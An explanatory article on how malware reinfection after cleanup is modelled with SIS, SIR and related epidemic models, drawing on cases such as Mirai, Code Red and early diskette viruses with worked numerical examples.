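# Reinfection after malware cleanup and the choice between SIS and SIR models

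## What happens to a host after cleanup, and how models describe it

Malware reinfection is the infection of a computer, device or website that had already been cleaned of malware. The risk depends largely on whether the owner also fixed the weakness that let the malware in. If so, the machine may be safe from that malware for good, but if not, it can be reinfected within minutes. Researchers who forecast the spread of malware use two models from the study of infectious disease to describe these cases. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), a cleaned machine is immune, while in the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), it is as vulnerable as before.

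Mirai, a malware family that hijacked several hundred thousand devices in 2016, infects network cameras and other devices that still have their factory passwords. It scans the internet for them and tries a list of 62 common default usernames and passwords. Once infected, a camera joins the scanning. Mirai sits only in the camera's working memory, so cutting the power removes it. *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, an archived October 2016 alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells owners to disconnect the camera, restart it while it is offline, replace the default password, and only then reconnect it. After these steps, Mirai can no longer log in with its password list. Restarting the camera without changing the password also removes the malware, but infected devices elsewhere are still trying that password, and CISA warns that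 Mirai could quickly retake the camera.

A host is one unit that malware can infect, such as a computer, a router, a camera or a website. In some recent experiments, it is a running session of an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools). A host is infected while malware is present on it and able to run. Cleanup ends the infection. Closing the way in is a separate step, which means patching the flaw, changing the password or revoking the stolen credential that the malware used. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US standards institute NIST, puts both steps under "eradication". That makes sense as advice because responders should do both, but forecasting needs separate terms because people often do one without the other.

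Reinfection is a new infection of a host that had been fully clean. Relapse is the return of an infection that cleanup had not fully removed. Doctors make the same distinction for tuberculosis. *Classifying recurrent Mycobacterium tuberculosis cases in Georgia using MIRU-VNTR typing* defines a recurrence as relapse if treatment had failed to eliminate the earlier infection, and as reinfection if a different strain caused the new episode. Comparing strains can't always distinguish the two, because a patient can catch a genetically identical strain a second time, which *Interpreting whole genome sequencing for investigating tuberculosis transmission* calls a fundamental limitation. The problem is probably worse for malware, because copies of a worm are often byte-for-byte identical. Finding the same file on a host a week after cleanup therefore doesn't show whether the host was reinfected or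 relapsed.

### Compartments, rates and two arrows

Epidemic models ignore nearly all the details of individual machines. They sort hosts into a few classes, called compartments, and specify how fast hosts move between them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014), a review of the field, sets out the standard scheme. A susceptible host becomes infected (S → I) only through contact with an infected host. It later leaves the infected compartment on its own, after a time that does not depend on other hosts. SIS and SIR differ only in where the host goes next. In SIS, it becomes susceptible again (I → S) and can be reinfected any number of times. In SIR, it moves to the recovered compartment (I → R) and stays there. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (2022), which applies both models to cyber risk, attributes the difference entirely to whether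 hosts gain immunity.

Each arrow has a rate, which is a chance per unit of time. The cleanup rate, gamma, is the chance per day (or hour) that an infected host becomes clean. If gamma is 0.2 per day, the average infection lasts 1/0.2 = 5 days. Modelers usually simplify by assuming that the rate is constant, so a camera infected a month ago is no more likely to be restarted today than one infected this morning. But Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that for many diseases the infectious period clusters around a typical length. The same is probably true of infections in an office that scans all its computers every Friday.

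The spread rate, beta, is the number of new infections that one infected host causes per unit of time when all other hosts are susceptible. A susceptible host's risk of infection per unit of time, which epidemiologists call the force of infection, is beta multiplied by the fraction of hosts currently infected. This simplest form assumes that every host is equally likely to meet every other, which fits a worm that picks internet addresses at random reasonably well but poorly fits a virus that spreads through address books.

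Writers on malware have disagreed about whether to model a cleaned computer as susceptible again (SIS) or immune (SIR). *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) groups computer viruses with variants of flu, as infections that a recovered individual can catch again. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, reject SIS for the spread of a single worm because, they argue, a computer is more likely to be immune to that worm once someone has patched or cleaned it. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, say that SIR often fits better when a patch or an antivirus signature is available.

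The argument from immunity relies on the phrase "patched or cleaned", which combines two acts with different results. Code Red, the worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, resided in memory, as Mirai does. Serazzi and Zanero write that a reboot removed the worm but didn't prevent reinfection, while the patch made the server invulnerable to it. Zou and colleagues themselves mention that a rebooted server became susceptible again. Servers infected by the same worm could therefore follow either I → S or I → R, depending on whether the administrator only rebooted them or installed the patch.

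### What "removal" can mean

The R in SIR often stands for "removed". Zou and colleagues use the word for any host that is immune or dead, which they describe as out of the worm's circulation, and they include hosts the worm never reached. The human countermeasures they list include cleaning, patching, filtering a worm's traffic and unplugging the machine, which do not all leave a host in the same condition. There are five outcomes to distinguish.

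| Outcome | What it looks like for a camera | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned and closed | The owner restarts it offline and sets a new password | I → R |
| Cleaned and still open | The owner restarts it and keeps the factory password | I → S |
| Closed, then reopened | The owner sets a new password, and a later reset brings the factory one back | I → R, then R → S |
| Never fully cleaned | Part of the malware survives the restart | None: the host stays in I |
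| Taken offline | The owner unplugs it and puts it in a drawer | I → R for as long as it stays there |

The immunity in the top row covers only one route of infection. A new password doesn't protect a camera from malware that exploits a flaw in its software, and by November 2016 a descendant of Mirai was attacking routers through such a flaw, according to CISA's updated alert. A host can therefore be in R for one strain and in S for the next, which is why Zou and colleagues limit their argument against SIS to a single worm.

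Wong and Tai (2026), in *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, give two reasons for treating cleaned machines as susceptible: patches are incomplete, or users repeatedly disable their protection. An incomplete patch is a good reason, because the machine is still vulnerable. But if a user disables protection a month after cleanup, the machine was immune in the meantime, so neither SIS nor SIR fits. This case needs the SIRS model, which *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes as temporary immunity, with SIS and SIR as special cases. SIRS becomes SIR if immunity never lapses and SIS if it lapses immediately.

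VPNFilter infected hundreds of thousands of home and office routers. The malware's first stage survives a restart but its second stage does not, so a reboot only partly cleans the router. *Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide*, a May 2018 alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, recommended a reboot only to disrupt the malware temporarily. It warned that the second stage could download itself again unless defenders first removed the first stage and blocked its traffic. A router that still carries the first stage remains in the model's infected compartment, even if it goes quiet for an hour. Recording the silence as a cleanup and the malware's return as a reinfection would overcount reinfections. Unlike reinfection, which becomes rarer as other infected hosts disappear, this kind of relapse can happen even when no other router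 is infected.

Reinfection from a backup falls between the two cases. NIST points out that a backup can capture malware, and that restoring the backup can then restore the malware. The host may have been clean in between, so this counts as reinfection, but it doesn't require another infected host to be running at the time, and neither SIS nor SIR has a transition for it.

An unplugged host neither spreads malware nor catches it, so while it is away it behaves like a recovered one. It may be susceptible or infected when it returns. A camera infected with Mirai loses the malware when it loses power, but comes back susceptible if nobody changed the password. A laptop with malware on its disk comes back infected. Only a host that its owner scraps or repairs belongs in R permanently.

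Several of these outcomes look alike from outside. In the Code Red data that Zou and colleagues used, the observers counted an infected server as deactivated once its unsolicited traffic stopped. They knew that this count included servers that had been patched, rebooted or filtered. The patched servers had moved to R and the rebooted ones to S, but the filtered ones might still have been infected, with their traffic blocked before it reached the observers.

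### R0, the endemic level and the reinfection rate

Suppose 100,000 cameras share a factory password. An infected camera would infect 0.3 others per day if all the others were susceptible (beta = 0.3), and owners restart infected cameras at a rate of 0.2 per day (gamma = 0.2). Dividing beta by gamma gives an R0 of 1.5, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes before its own cleanup in a fully susceptible population. When R0 is below 1, each infected host infects fewer than one other on average, and the malware dies out under either model. The choice between SIS and SIR matters for long-run survival when R0 is above 1.

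If the owners never change the password, the cameras follow the SIS model. The infection grows until a third of them have it. At that point only two thirds of the cameras are still susceptible, so each infected camera causes 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 new infections a day, which equals the rate at which owners clean infected cameras. Each day owners clean about 6,700 cameras and about 6,700 others catch the malware, and in the model this continues indefinitely. The steady fraction of infected cameras is called the endemic level.

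If every owner sets a new password at the restart, beta, gamma and R0 are unchanged, but each cleanup now leaves the malware one fewer target. It runs short of cameras to infect and disappears. *Epidemics models in Networks* draws the general lesson that under SIR "the epidemic always ends". Whoever pays for the cleaning can therefore expect the work to end, even if nobody speeds it up. Under SIS, the same effort holds infection at a constant level, and ending it requires either pushing R0 below 1 or starting to close the malware's way in.

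Telling which situation one is in requires a measured reinfection rate, and observers usually have something else, namely the share F of cleaned hosts that malware retook within some time t. The conversion goes through the hazard, which *A mathematical model and inference method for bacterial colonization in hospital units* defines as the probability of an event per unit of time as the interval shrinks towards zero. If the hazard has a constant value h, the chance that a host escapes until time t is e^(−ht). The share retaken is then F = 1 − e^(−ht), and solving for h gives

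$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-F)}{t}$$

Health economists use the same two formulas to turn trial results into inputs for cost models, as in *Adding rituximab to chemotherapy for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma patients in Indonesia*.

Suppose a technician restarts 100 of the infected cameras without changing their passwords, and 50 are reinfected within 7 days. The hazard is −ln(0.5)/7, or 0.099 per day. Dividing 50% by 7 gives 0.071, which is too low because it counts cameras as still at risk after they have been reinfected. The technician also has to monitor the cameras throughout the week. NIST warns that a host with an open vulnerability may be disinfected and reinfected several times, and a single check on day 7 could miss a camera that was reinfected earlier in the week but cleared by a restart on day 6.

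The figure of 0.099 matches the force of infection in the example, 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 per day, not beta. The force of infection depends on how common infection is elsewhere. If only 1% of all cameras had been infected that week, the same unprotected cameras would have faced a hazard of 0.003 per day, and about two of the hundred would have been reinfected. A low reinfection count can therefore mean that the hosts are immune, or just that they faced few attacks.

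The formula also holds only if all the cleaned hosts run the same risk of reinfection. Suppose instead that the technician had changed the password on 50 of the 100 cameras, and that the malware reinfected all of the other 50 in a week of much heavier scanning. F is again 50% and the formula again gives 0.099 per day. That rate implies about 25 more reinfections in the second week, but there would be none, because the only cameras still clean are those with new passwords.

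## Theory: what SIS and SIR predict from the same spread and cleanup rates

Let s, i and r be the fractions of hosts that are susceptible, infected and immune. The SIS equations are

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i + \gamma i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i$$

and the SIR equations are

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i$$

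In both models, βsi is the rate of new infections and γi is the rate of cleanups, so the equation for infected hosts is the same. The only difference is that cleaned hosts return to s in SIS and move to r in SIR. Papers often call γ the "recovery rate" in either case, but Spyridopoulos, Maraslis and colleagues point out in *A Game Theoretical Method for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Malware Dissemination Prevention* that "recovery" means disinfecting a host in SIS and immunising it in SIR.

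The threshold comes from rewriting the shared equation as di/dt = (βs − γ)i. Early in an outbreak nearly every host is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − γ. That rate is positive only if β is larger than γ, which means R0 is above 1.

The two models also share a threshold on a network where every host has k neighbours and malware spreads along each link at rate β. For SIS, Kooij and van der Molen (2012) prove in *On the Malware Front* that malware persists only if β/γ is above 1/k. For SIR, *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (2006) shows that a small initial infection stays small if β/γ is below 1 divided by the network's spectral radius, a measure of how densely its hosts are connected. On this network the spectral radius is k, so the threshold is again 1/k.

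### A plateau or a peak

In SIS every host is either susceptible or infected, so s = 1 − i. Growth stops when β(1 − i) = γ, which gives the endemic level

$$i^* = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

The path to it is an S-shaped logistic curve. If a fraction i₀ is infected at the start,

$$i(t) = \frac{i^*}{1 + \left(\frac{i^*}{i_0} - 1\right)e^{-(\beta-\gamma)t}}$$

Solomon derived this curve for PC viruses in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, replying to press claims that the viruses were doubling every two or three months. The doubling is real at first, but it slows as infected machines increasingly come into contact with machines that already have the virus.

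In SIR the susceptible fraction can only fall. Infection grows until s reaches 1/R0 and shrinks afterwards, because each infected host then infects fewer than one other before its cleanup. Dividing di/dt by ds/dt removes time from the equations:

$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 s}$$

Integrating from a start with almost no infection gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0. Setting s = 1/R0 gives the height of the peak,

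$$i_{max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

and setting i = 0 gives the fraction z of hosts that the malware infects over the whole outbreak:

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

This final-size equation has no simple formula for z, but you can find z on a calculator by repeated substitution. The equation has the same form as the reinfection formula 1 − e^(−ht) because the hazard each host faces adds up to R0·z over the whole outbreak, so a fraction e^(−R0·z) of hosts escapes infection.

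If the owners of the 100,000 cameras are slower and restart infected cameras at a rate of 0.1 a day, with beta still 0.3 a day, R0 is now 3. Starting from ten infected cameras on day 0, the number infected at first grows at a rate of about 0.2 a day in both models, doubling every three and a half days. On day 30, SIS has about 3,800 infected cameras and SIR about 3,700. That difference is too small to show whether the owners are changing their passwords.

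On day 50, the SIR outbreak is at its peak, with 30% of cameras infected, while under SIS 51% are infected and the share is still climbing towards 67%. The SIR outbreak then dies out after infecting 94% of the cameras, and owners do about 94,000 cleanups in total. Under SIS, owners do about that many every two weeks once infections level off.

| | Cleanup rate 0.1 a day | Cleanup rate 0.2 a day |
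|---|---|---|
| R0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Early growth | 0.2 a day | 0.1 a day |
| SIS: infected in the long run | 67% | 33% |
| SIS: cleanups per day in the long run | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| SIR: infected at the peak | 30% | 6% |
| SIR: infected at some point | 94% | 58% |

Doubling the cleanup rate halves the endemic level in SIS but leaves the number of cleanups per day unchanged, because owners find infections twice as fast among half as many infected cameras. The daily totals match exactly only because of the rates used here (the total peaks at 7,500 when gamma is 0.15), but the example still shows that a steady count of cleanups is weak evidence of how well a defence is working.

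Faster cleanup helps more in SIR. The peak falls by almost four fifths and comes at about day 80 instead of day 50, which leaves more time to prepare a patch. About 36,000 cameras that would have caught the malware never do. Since each infection also lasts five days instead of ten, the total time that cameras spend infected falls by more than two thirds. Raising the cleanup rate, gamma, above 0.3 would end the outbreak in either model.

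### How long an infection lasts

The equations treat hosts as a continuous quantity, so infection can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Real hosts come in whole numbers, and the last infected one can be cleaned before it infects another. Chance matters at the start and end of an outbreak, when few hosts are infected, but hardly matters when numbers are large. When Zou and colleagues ran their Code Red simulation 100 times with a million hosts, the runs never differed by more than 0.227% of the population.

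*Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) notes that an outbreak must stop "sooner or later" if immunity lasts and no new susceptible hosts arrive. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains why this happens fairly soon even in a huge population. The initial growth and the final decline each take a time proportional to the logarithm of the population size, and the large middle part of the outbreak takes about the same time whatever the population size. In the camera example with the slower owners, the number of infected cameras falls to about one after six months. With a million cameras instead of 100,000, this would take only about 40 days longer.

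In SIS, an infection above the threshold tends to return to its endemic level. If owners clean unusually many cameras one week, more cameras are susceptible the next, and each remaining infection causes more than one new infection. The malware dies out only if cleanups outnumber new infections by chance many times in a row, and every added host makes the necessary run longer. *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020) proves for a model with discrete time steps that the mean time to extinction above the threshold grows exponentially with population size.

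The average time until the infection dies out rises steeply with the number of cameras. With beta at 0.3 and gamma at 0.2, an infection that starts at the endemic level lasts about 17 months on average among 50 cameras, about 33 years among 100, and tens of thousands of years among 200. Exactly at the threshold, the expected time grows only with the square root of the population, according to *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013).

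No malware has had stable conditions for 33 years, so these figures only mean that chance alone won't end the infection, though a change in conditions can. *Large population asymptotics for a multitype stochastic SIS epidemic model in randomly switched environment* (2021) studies an infection whose conditions switch at random between states. In one of its examples, spread and cleanup are exactly balanced in one state, and the infection can disappear during a long enough spell there. The mean time to extinction then increases more slowly than exponentially with population size, even though the infection grows on average. *A Time-dependent SIS-model*, which researchers applied to the Conficker worm, builds changing conditions into its equations.

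### Diskette viruses and the choice of SIS

According to Serazzi and Zanero, the first complete mathematical model of computer virus spread applied SIS to a directed random graph, a network of one-way links. The model was part of a series of IBM studies in the early 1990s and suited PC users who swapped diskettes with a few partners. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe recovery as a daily probability that someone discovers the infection on a PC, cleans it up and returns the PC to the uninfected pool.

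That was a reasonable choice for the time. The common viruses of 1995 infected a PC when somebody started it from an infected diskette. Removing the virus did not protect the PC from the next infected diskette, and no patch existed that would, although antivirus software could catch a known virus. Solomon made the same assumption, but added from experience that owners often installed antivirus software after an infection and then let it fall into disuse because outbreaks were rare. He modelled this as a higher chance of detection rather than as immunity. With one set of his numbers, raising that chance from 0.01 to 0.5 on infected machines lowers the endemic level from 90% to 15%.

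IBM had unusually good data to compare with its models. For six years the group logged the date, place, virus and number of infected PCs for every incident in a population of several hundred thousand PCs. Some viruses leveled off as SIS predicts: Jerusalem at the end of 1990, Stoned in 1991 and Form by the end of 1994. But a plateau in incidents doesn't establish that cleaned PCs were catching the virus again. Companies kept buying new PCs, and an SIR model with a steady supply of new susceptible hosts can also have an endemic level. To tell the two apart, the group would have had to follow individual cleaned machines, which its incident log was not designed to do, so it was assuming that cleaned PCs became susceptible again.

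A better test came by accident in March 1992. News stories warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March, and people around the world checked their PCs. They found far more copies of other viruses, especially Stoned, than of Michelangelo. Reported incidents fell for a few months and then rose again. SIS predicts this rebound after a mass cleanup because cleaned machines can be infected again. If the checks had made most PCs immune, the rebound should have been weaker. However, White and colleagues call the later course of incidents "rather complicated", and people also bought a great deal of antivirus software because of the scare. The episode is therefore some evidence for SIS, but not conclusive.

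The later declines came mainly from changes in beta and gamma rather than from immunity. Stoned could spread only through the A: drive and had started on 5.25-inch diskettes, so its beta fell as PCs switched to 3.5-inch A: drives. Jerusalem often stopped Windows from starting, so users had to remove it even if they didn't know what it was, and its gamma rose. White and colleagues reject antivirus software as the main explanation because it detected all the common viruses, but only some of them declined.

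The basic SIS model does not easily explain why so few machines were infected. To settle at 1% of hosts, a virus needs an R0 of about 1.01, and it would be a strange coincidence for many viruses to be that close to the threshold. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) offers a different explanation for the low numbers in well-protected businesses. When staff there find an infected machine, they also check the machines around it, which the paper calls a "kill signal". This removes infections faster than a constant gamma would, without making any host immune.

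### Infection from outside

Kephart and White concluded in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that the companies they monitored were below the epidemic threshold. Viruses kept arriving on diskettes, infected a few PCs and died out. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs while the companies were introducing antivirus measures and 1.6 in 1991. If each infected PC infects R others on average and R is below 1, the average incident reaches 1/(1 − R) PCs. The measured sizes correspond to an R of about 0.7 at first and 0.4 later. These figures are rough because the averages include incidents of size zero, in which staff caught a diskette before it infected any PC.

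The SIS model needs one more term for this situation. If every susceptible host also faces a constant hazard ε from outside the population,

$$\frac{di}{dt} = (\beta i + \varepsilon)(1 - i) - \gamma i$$

When infections also arrive from outside, zero infection is no longer an equilibrium, whatever the value of R0. With beta at 0.3, gamma at 0.6 and an outside hazard of 0.001 a day, R0 is only 0.5, yet about 0.33% of hosts are infected in the long run. In a population of 100,000, around 100 infections a day arrive from outside and lead to about 100 more through spread between hosts. Wierman and Marchette named this variant in *Modeling computer virus prevalence with a susceptible-infected-susceptible model with reintroduction*.

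The outside source can also be a group of neglected machines on the same network. Kooij and van der Molen model a network where a fifth of hosts have no defence and are never cleaned, while the rest are protected well enough to have an R0 of 0.5. All of the neglected hosts end up infected, and so do 13% of the protected ones. An administrator who saw only the protected machines might conclude that cleanup was failing, when the neglected hosts were reinfecting them.

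Reintroduction makes the difference between SIS and SIR larger. Suppose malware with an R0 of 3 has died out and one infected host arrives. Under SIS, every other host is susceptible, so the infected host would infect three others on average and has about a two-in-three chance of starting another full epidemic. After an SIR outbreak, only 6% of hosts are still susceptible, so it would infect 0.18 others on average and the malware would soon disappear again.

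### Networks with hubs

Physicists returned to SIS in 2001 with another explanation of how weakly spreading viruses survive. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks in which most hosts have few contacts and a few hubs have enormous numbers of them. In the usual approximation, malware persists on a network if its spread rate per link, divided by its cleanup rate, is above

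$$\frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle}$$

which is the average number of contacts divided by the average of its square. Hubs have a huge effect on the square. As a scale-free network grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and even malware that spreads very slowly can persist. In networks without extreme hubs, the same authors found in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, the ordinary threshold returns.

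Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared their model with data from real computer virus epidemics, but they assumed that cleaned hosts become susceptible again immediately and did not measure whether this happens. The missing threshold does not depend on that assumption. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that the threshold also vanishes for SIR, although a large SIR outbreak still ends, whereas under SIS the infection persists. The lack of a threshold is therefore evidence about how hosts are connected and does not show whether cleaned hosts are immune.

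### Code Red and the turn to SIR

White and colleagues noticed in 1995 that diskette viruses circulated for years, while the few internet worms seen by then had spread fast and disappeared within hours or days, once people had removed them and strengthened their defences. Code Red fitted this description in July 2001, and administrators could make a server immune by patching it.

Zou and colleagues therefore started from SIR, but they thought it left out most of the patching. In the standard model only infected hosts become immune, whereas administrators were also patching servers that the worm had not yet reached. Zou and colleagues added a class Q for these servers. With S, I and Q as numbers of hosts, J as the number infected so far and μ as a constant that sets the speed of patching, the additions are

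$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta(t) S I - \frac{dQ}{dt}, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = \mu S J$$

The "two-factor" model adds two effects to plain SIR that slow the worm's spread. Patching speeds up as the worm becomes better known and slows down as unpatched servers run out. The spread rate also falls as infections rise, because the worm's own traffic overloads routers.

The two-factor model reproduced the fall in Code Red's activity in the last hours of 19 July, which a model without any recovery could not. It also estimated that about 60% of the vulnerable servers online were infected by 19:00 UTC, whereas earlier researchers had concluded that nearly all of them were.

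The fit is weak evidence about recovery, though. Zou and colleagues took the removal of infected hosts directly from the standard SIR model, with a constant gamma and permanent immunity, and chose parameter values that matched the data. Patching, cleanup and slower scanning all bend the curve in the same direction, so a good match doesn't show that each part of the model is right. One of the main datasets also could not have revealed reinfection, because it recorded only the first attack from each internet address. If an administrator rebooted a server and the worm reinfected it an hour later, the dataset would not have counted it again.

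Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed, and started again on 1 August, so its two outbreaks can be compared. If every cleaned server had been susceptible and nothing else had changed, the second outbreak should have been about as large as the first. Serazzi and Zanero report 359,000 infected hosts in July and a peak of 275,000 in August, and attribute the lower number to patching in between. The July figure is a running total, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But administrators had downloaded the patch more than a million times by the August outbreak, which Zou and colleagues also describe as much less damaging. Many servers had clearly become immune, but the totals don't separate servers that were infected in July from those the worm had never reached, and only the previously infected ones can help decide between SIS and SIR.

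## Theory: immunity that is partial, temporary or given to only some hosts

Neither SIS nor SIR fits a worm like Code Red exactly, because some administrators patched their servers and others only rebooted them. A model that covers both cases needs the share of cleanups that also close the way in. Call this share p. The other cleanups, a share of 1 − p, return the host to the susceptible state. Immunity can also lapse, for instance when a factory reset restores a camera's old password. The immunity-loss rate, ω (omega), is the chance per day that an immune host becomes susceptible again. With these two numbers added, the equations become

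$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i + (1-p)\gamma i + \omega r, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = p\gamma i - \omega r$$

The equation for infected hosts is the same as in SIS and SIR, so p and ω don't affect R0 or early growth. Fixing hosts only after malware has infected them therefore can't prevent an outbreak, but it does change how the outbreak ends.

At a steady level of infection, all three rates of change are zero. The second equation then gives s = 1/R0, and the third gives r = pγi/ω. Since the three fractions add up to 1, the endemic level is

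$$i^* = \frac{1 - 1/R_0}{1 + p\gamma/\omega}$$

If p = 0, this is the SIS result. If ω = 0 and p > 0, the infection eventually dies out, because the number of immune hosts rises as long as any host is infected and never falls. SIR is the case where ω = 0 and p = 1.

The term pγ/ω is the average number of immune days a host gets for each day it spends infected. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, and the cleanup that ends it gives an average of p/ω days of immunity. In the example of 100,000 cameras, the spread rate is 0.3 a day and the cleanup rate is 0.1 a day, so R0 is 3. If every owner sets a new password at cleanup and it lasts a year on average, cameras get 36.5 immune days per infected day, and 1.8% of them are infected in the long run. If the new password lasts only 30 days on average, they get 3 immune days per infected day, and 17% are infected in the long run.

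| Cleanups that close the way in (p) | Immunity lasts 30 days | 1 year | 5 years | For good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 51% | 14% | 3.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 27% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0 |
| All | 17% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0 |

Even a small share of lasting fixes greatly reduces infections. Under SIS, a typical camera in this example is cleaned every 15 days, so even if only one cleanup in ten closes the way in, most cameras soon get a year of immunity. Raising p from 50% to 100% then only halves the remaining infections.

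The zeros in the last column don't show how long extinction can take. With permanent immunity and p at 10%, infections fall by only about 1% a day after the peak. The malware takes a little over three years to disappear, and owners do about 700,000 cleanups, compared with six months and 94,000 cleanups under SIR.

Temporary immunity can also produce waves. With p at 100% and a year of immunity, the first outbreak looks like SIR and peaks with about 30% of cameras infected. Infections then fall far below the endemic level, to roughly 70 cameras after seven months, because most cameras are immune. As immunity lapses, the infection returns in shrinking waves about nine months apart and settles at around 1,800 cameras. In a network of 1,000 cameras, the low point would be less than one infected camera, so the malware would probably die out there unless it arrived again from outside. Gomes, White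 and Medley (2004) found in *Infection, reinfection, and vaccination under suboptimal immune protection* that the spacing of such waves is highly sensitive to how fast immunity is lost.

With a constant ω, immunity is equally likely to lapse on any day, whereas an antivirus subscription may lapse after exactly a year. The formula for i* depends only on the average duration of immunity, but the infection may never settle at that level. In *Genuine and spurious bistability in a simple epidemic model with waning immunity*, Scarabel, Coldwell and Cassidy (2025) show that the shape of the distribution affects stability even when R0 and the average infectious period are fixed. In some cases, the infection can either settle at the endemic level or keep cycling, depending on the starting conditions.

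### Why immunity lapses

Lu and Zhu (2025), in *A novel SIR-based computer virus propagation model with Beddington-DeAngelis functional response*, suggest a way to estimate the immunity-loss rate from security records:

$$\omega \approx \lambda_v + \lambda_u(1-\eta)$$

Here λ_v is the rate at which people discover new vulnerabilities that get around a host's protection, λ_u is the rate of major software updates, and η is the chance that a host receives a new patch before the new threat reaches it. Suppose such a vulnerability is discovered every two years and there are four major updates a year. If 90% of patches arrive in time, ω is 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 a year, and immunity lasts about 13 months. If only half arrive in time, immunity lasts about five months, and the endemic level in the camera example (with p at 100%) rises from 1.6% to 4.3%.

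Lu and Zhu offer the formula as a conceptual link and do not fit it to data. The formula probably overstates the loss of immunity to a single strain of malware. A new vulnerability re-exposes a patched host only if the malware's developers start using it, and most software updates leave earlier patches in place.

Averaging over the year also hides whether hosts lose immunity one at a time or all at once. Factory resets happen to one camera at a time, as a constant ω assumes. But when malware starts exploiting a new flaw in a common product, every patched copy of that product becomes susceptible on the same day. This could cause a second full outbreak rather than a low endemic level, even if the average duration of immunity is the same.

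Machines can also be immune before any malware reaches them. In Lu and Zhu's model, some new computers arrive with protection installed. Gomes and colleagues studied the equivalent for people, vaccination at birth, and found that waning immunity can defeat even full coverage. If every new host arrives immune, the infection can die out only when

$$R_0 < 1 + \frac{\text{average duration of immunity}}{\text{average life of a host}}$$

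In their example, immunity lasts 55 years of a 70-year life, so R0 has to be below about 1.8. If owners replace cameras every five years and secure passwords last one year, R0 has to be below 1.2. With an R0 of 3, the passwords would have to last ten years, twice as long as owners keep the cameras.

In *The Impact of Quarantine Strategies on Malware Dynamics in a Network*, Al-Tuwairqi and Bahashwan (2022) make protection depend mainly on whether antivirus software is kept up to date. Computers with current software have a low infection rate, and the others have a high one. A computer moves to the weakly protected group when its software expires and returns when the owner updates it. Cleaned computers join the strongly protected group. The reproduction number is an average over the two groups.

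Suppose an infected computer would infect 3 others if every machine were weakly protected and 0.6 if every machine were strongly protected. The malware can spread when more than a sixth of machines are weakly protected. If antivirus software stays current for a year on average, owners have to renew it within 73 days on average to keep the malware from spreading. The renewal delay affects whether an outbreak starts, unlike p, which matters only once hosts have been infected.

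### Partial protection and the reinfection threshold

Cleanup can also reduce a host's risk of reinfection without eliminating it. Suppose a worm tries one of four exploits, chosen at random, each time it contacts a computer. If the owner patches three of the four flaws after cleanup, each contact is a quarter as likely to succeed, so the relative susceptibility, σ (sigma), is 0.25. If the worm tries all four exploits every time, patching three doesn't reduce the risk, and σ is 1.

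Epidemiologists call this kind of protection leaky. If every cleanup gives it and it never lapses, the equations are

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i + \sigma\beta r i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i - \sigma\beta r i$$

The model is SIR when σ = 0. When σ = 1, cleaned hosts are as susceptible as those never infected, so the model is SIS.

In a closed population, where no new hosts arrive, the never-infected hosts gradually run out. The malware can then survive only through reinfection. One infected host would infect σR0 others if all the others had been cleaned, so the infection persists only if σR0 is above 1. It settles at

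$$i^* = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma R_0}$$

With an R0 of 3, the malware persists if σ is above one third. Patching three of the four flaws brings σR0 to 0.75, and the malware dies out after one wave. Patching only two brings σR0 to 1.5, and a third of hosts are infected in the long run.

A fix that halves every host's risk (leaky protection) has a different long-run effect from one that fully protects half the hosts. Both halve the reinfection rate just after cleanup. But with an R0 of 3, the first leaves a third of hosts infected indefinitely, while the second ends the infection if the immunity is permanent. To tell them apart, an observer has to follow a group of cleaned hosts for long enough. Under leaky protection, malware eventually reinfects nearly all of them, but if half are fully immune, reinfections stop once it has reinfected the other half.

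Gomes and colleagues introduced the reinfection threshold, the point where R0 = 1/σ, in 2004. Their population was open, with births adding susceptible people. With σ at 0.25, they found that infection was rare when R0 was below 4 and common when it was above. Their equations give an endemic level of 0.3% at an R0 of 3, about 3% at 4 and 20% at 5. They concluded that a population behaves roughly like SIR below the threshold and like SIS above it.

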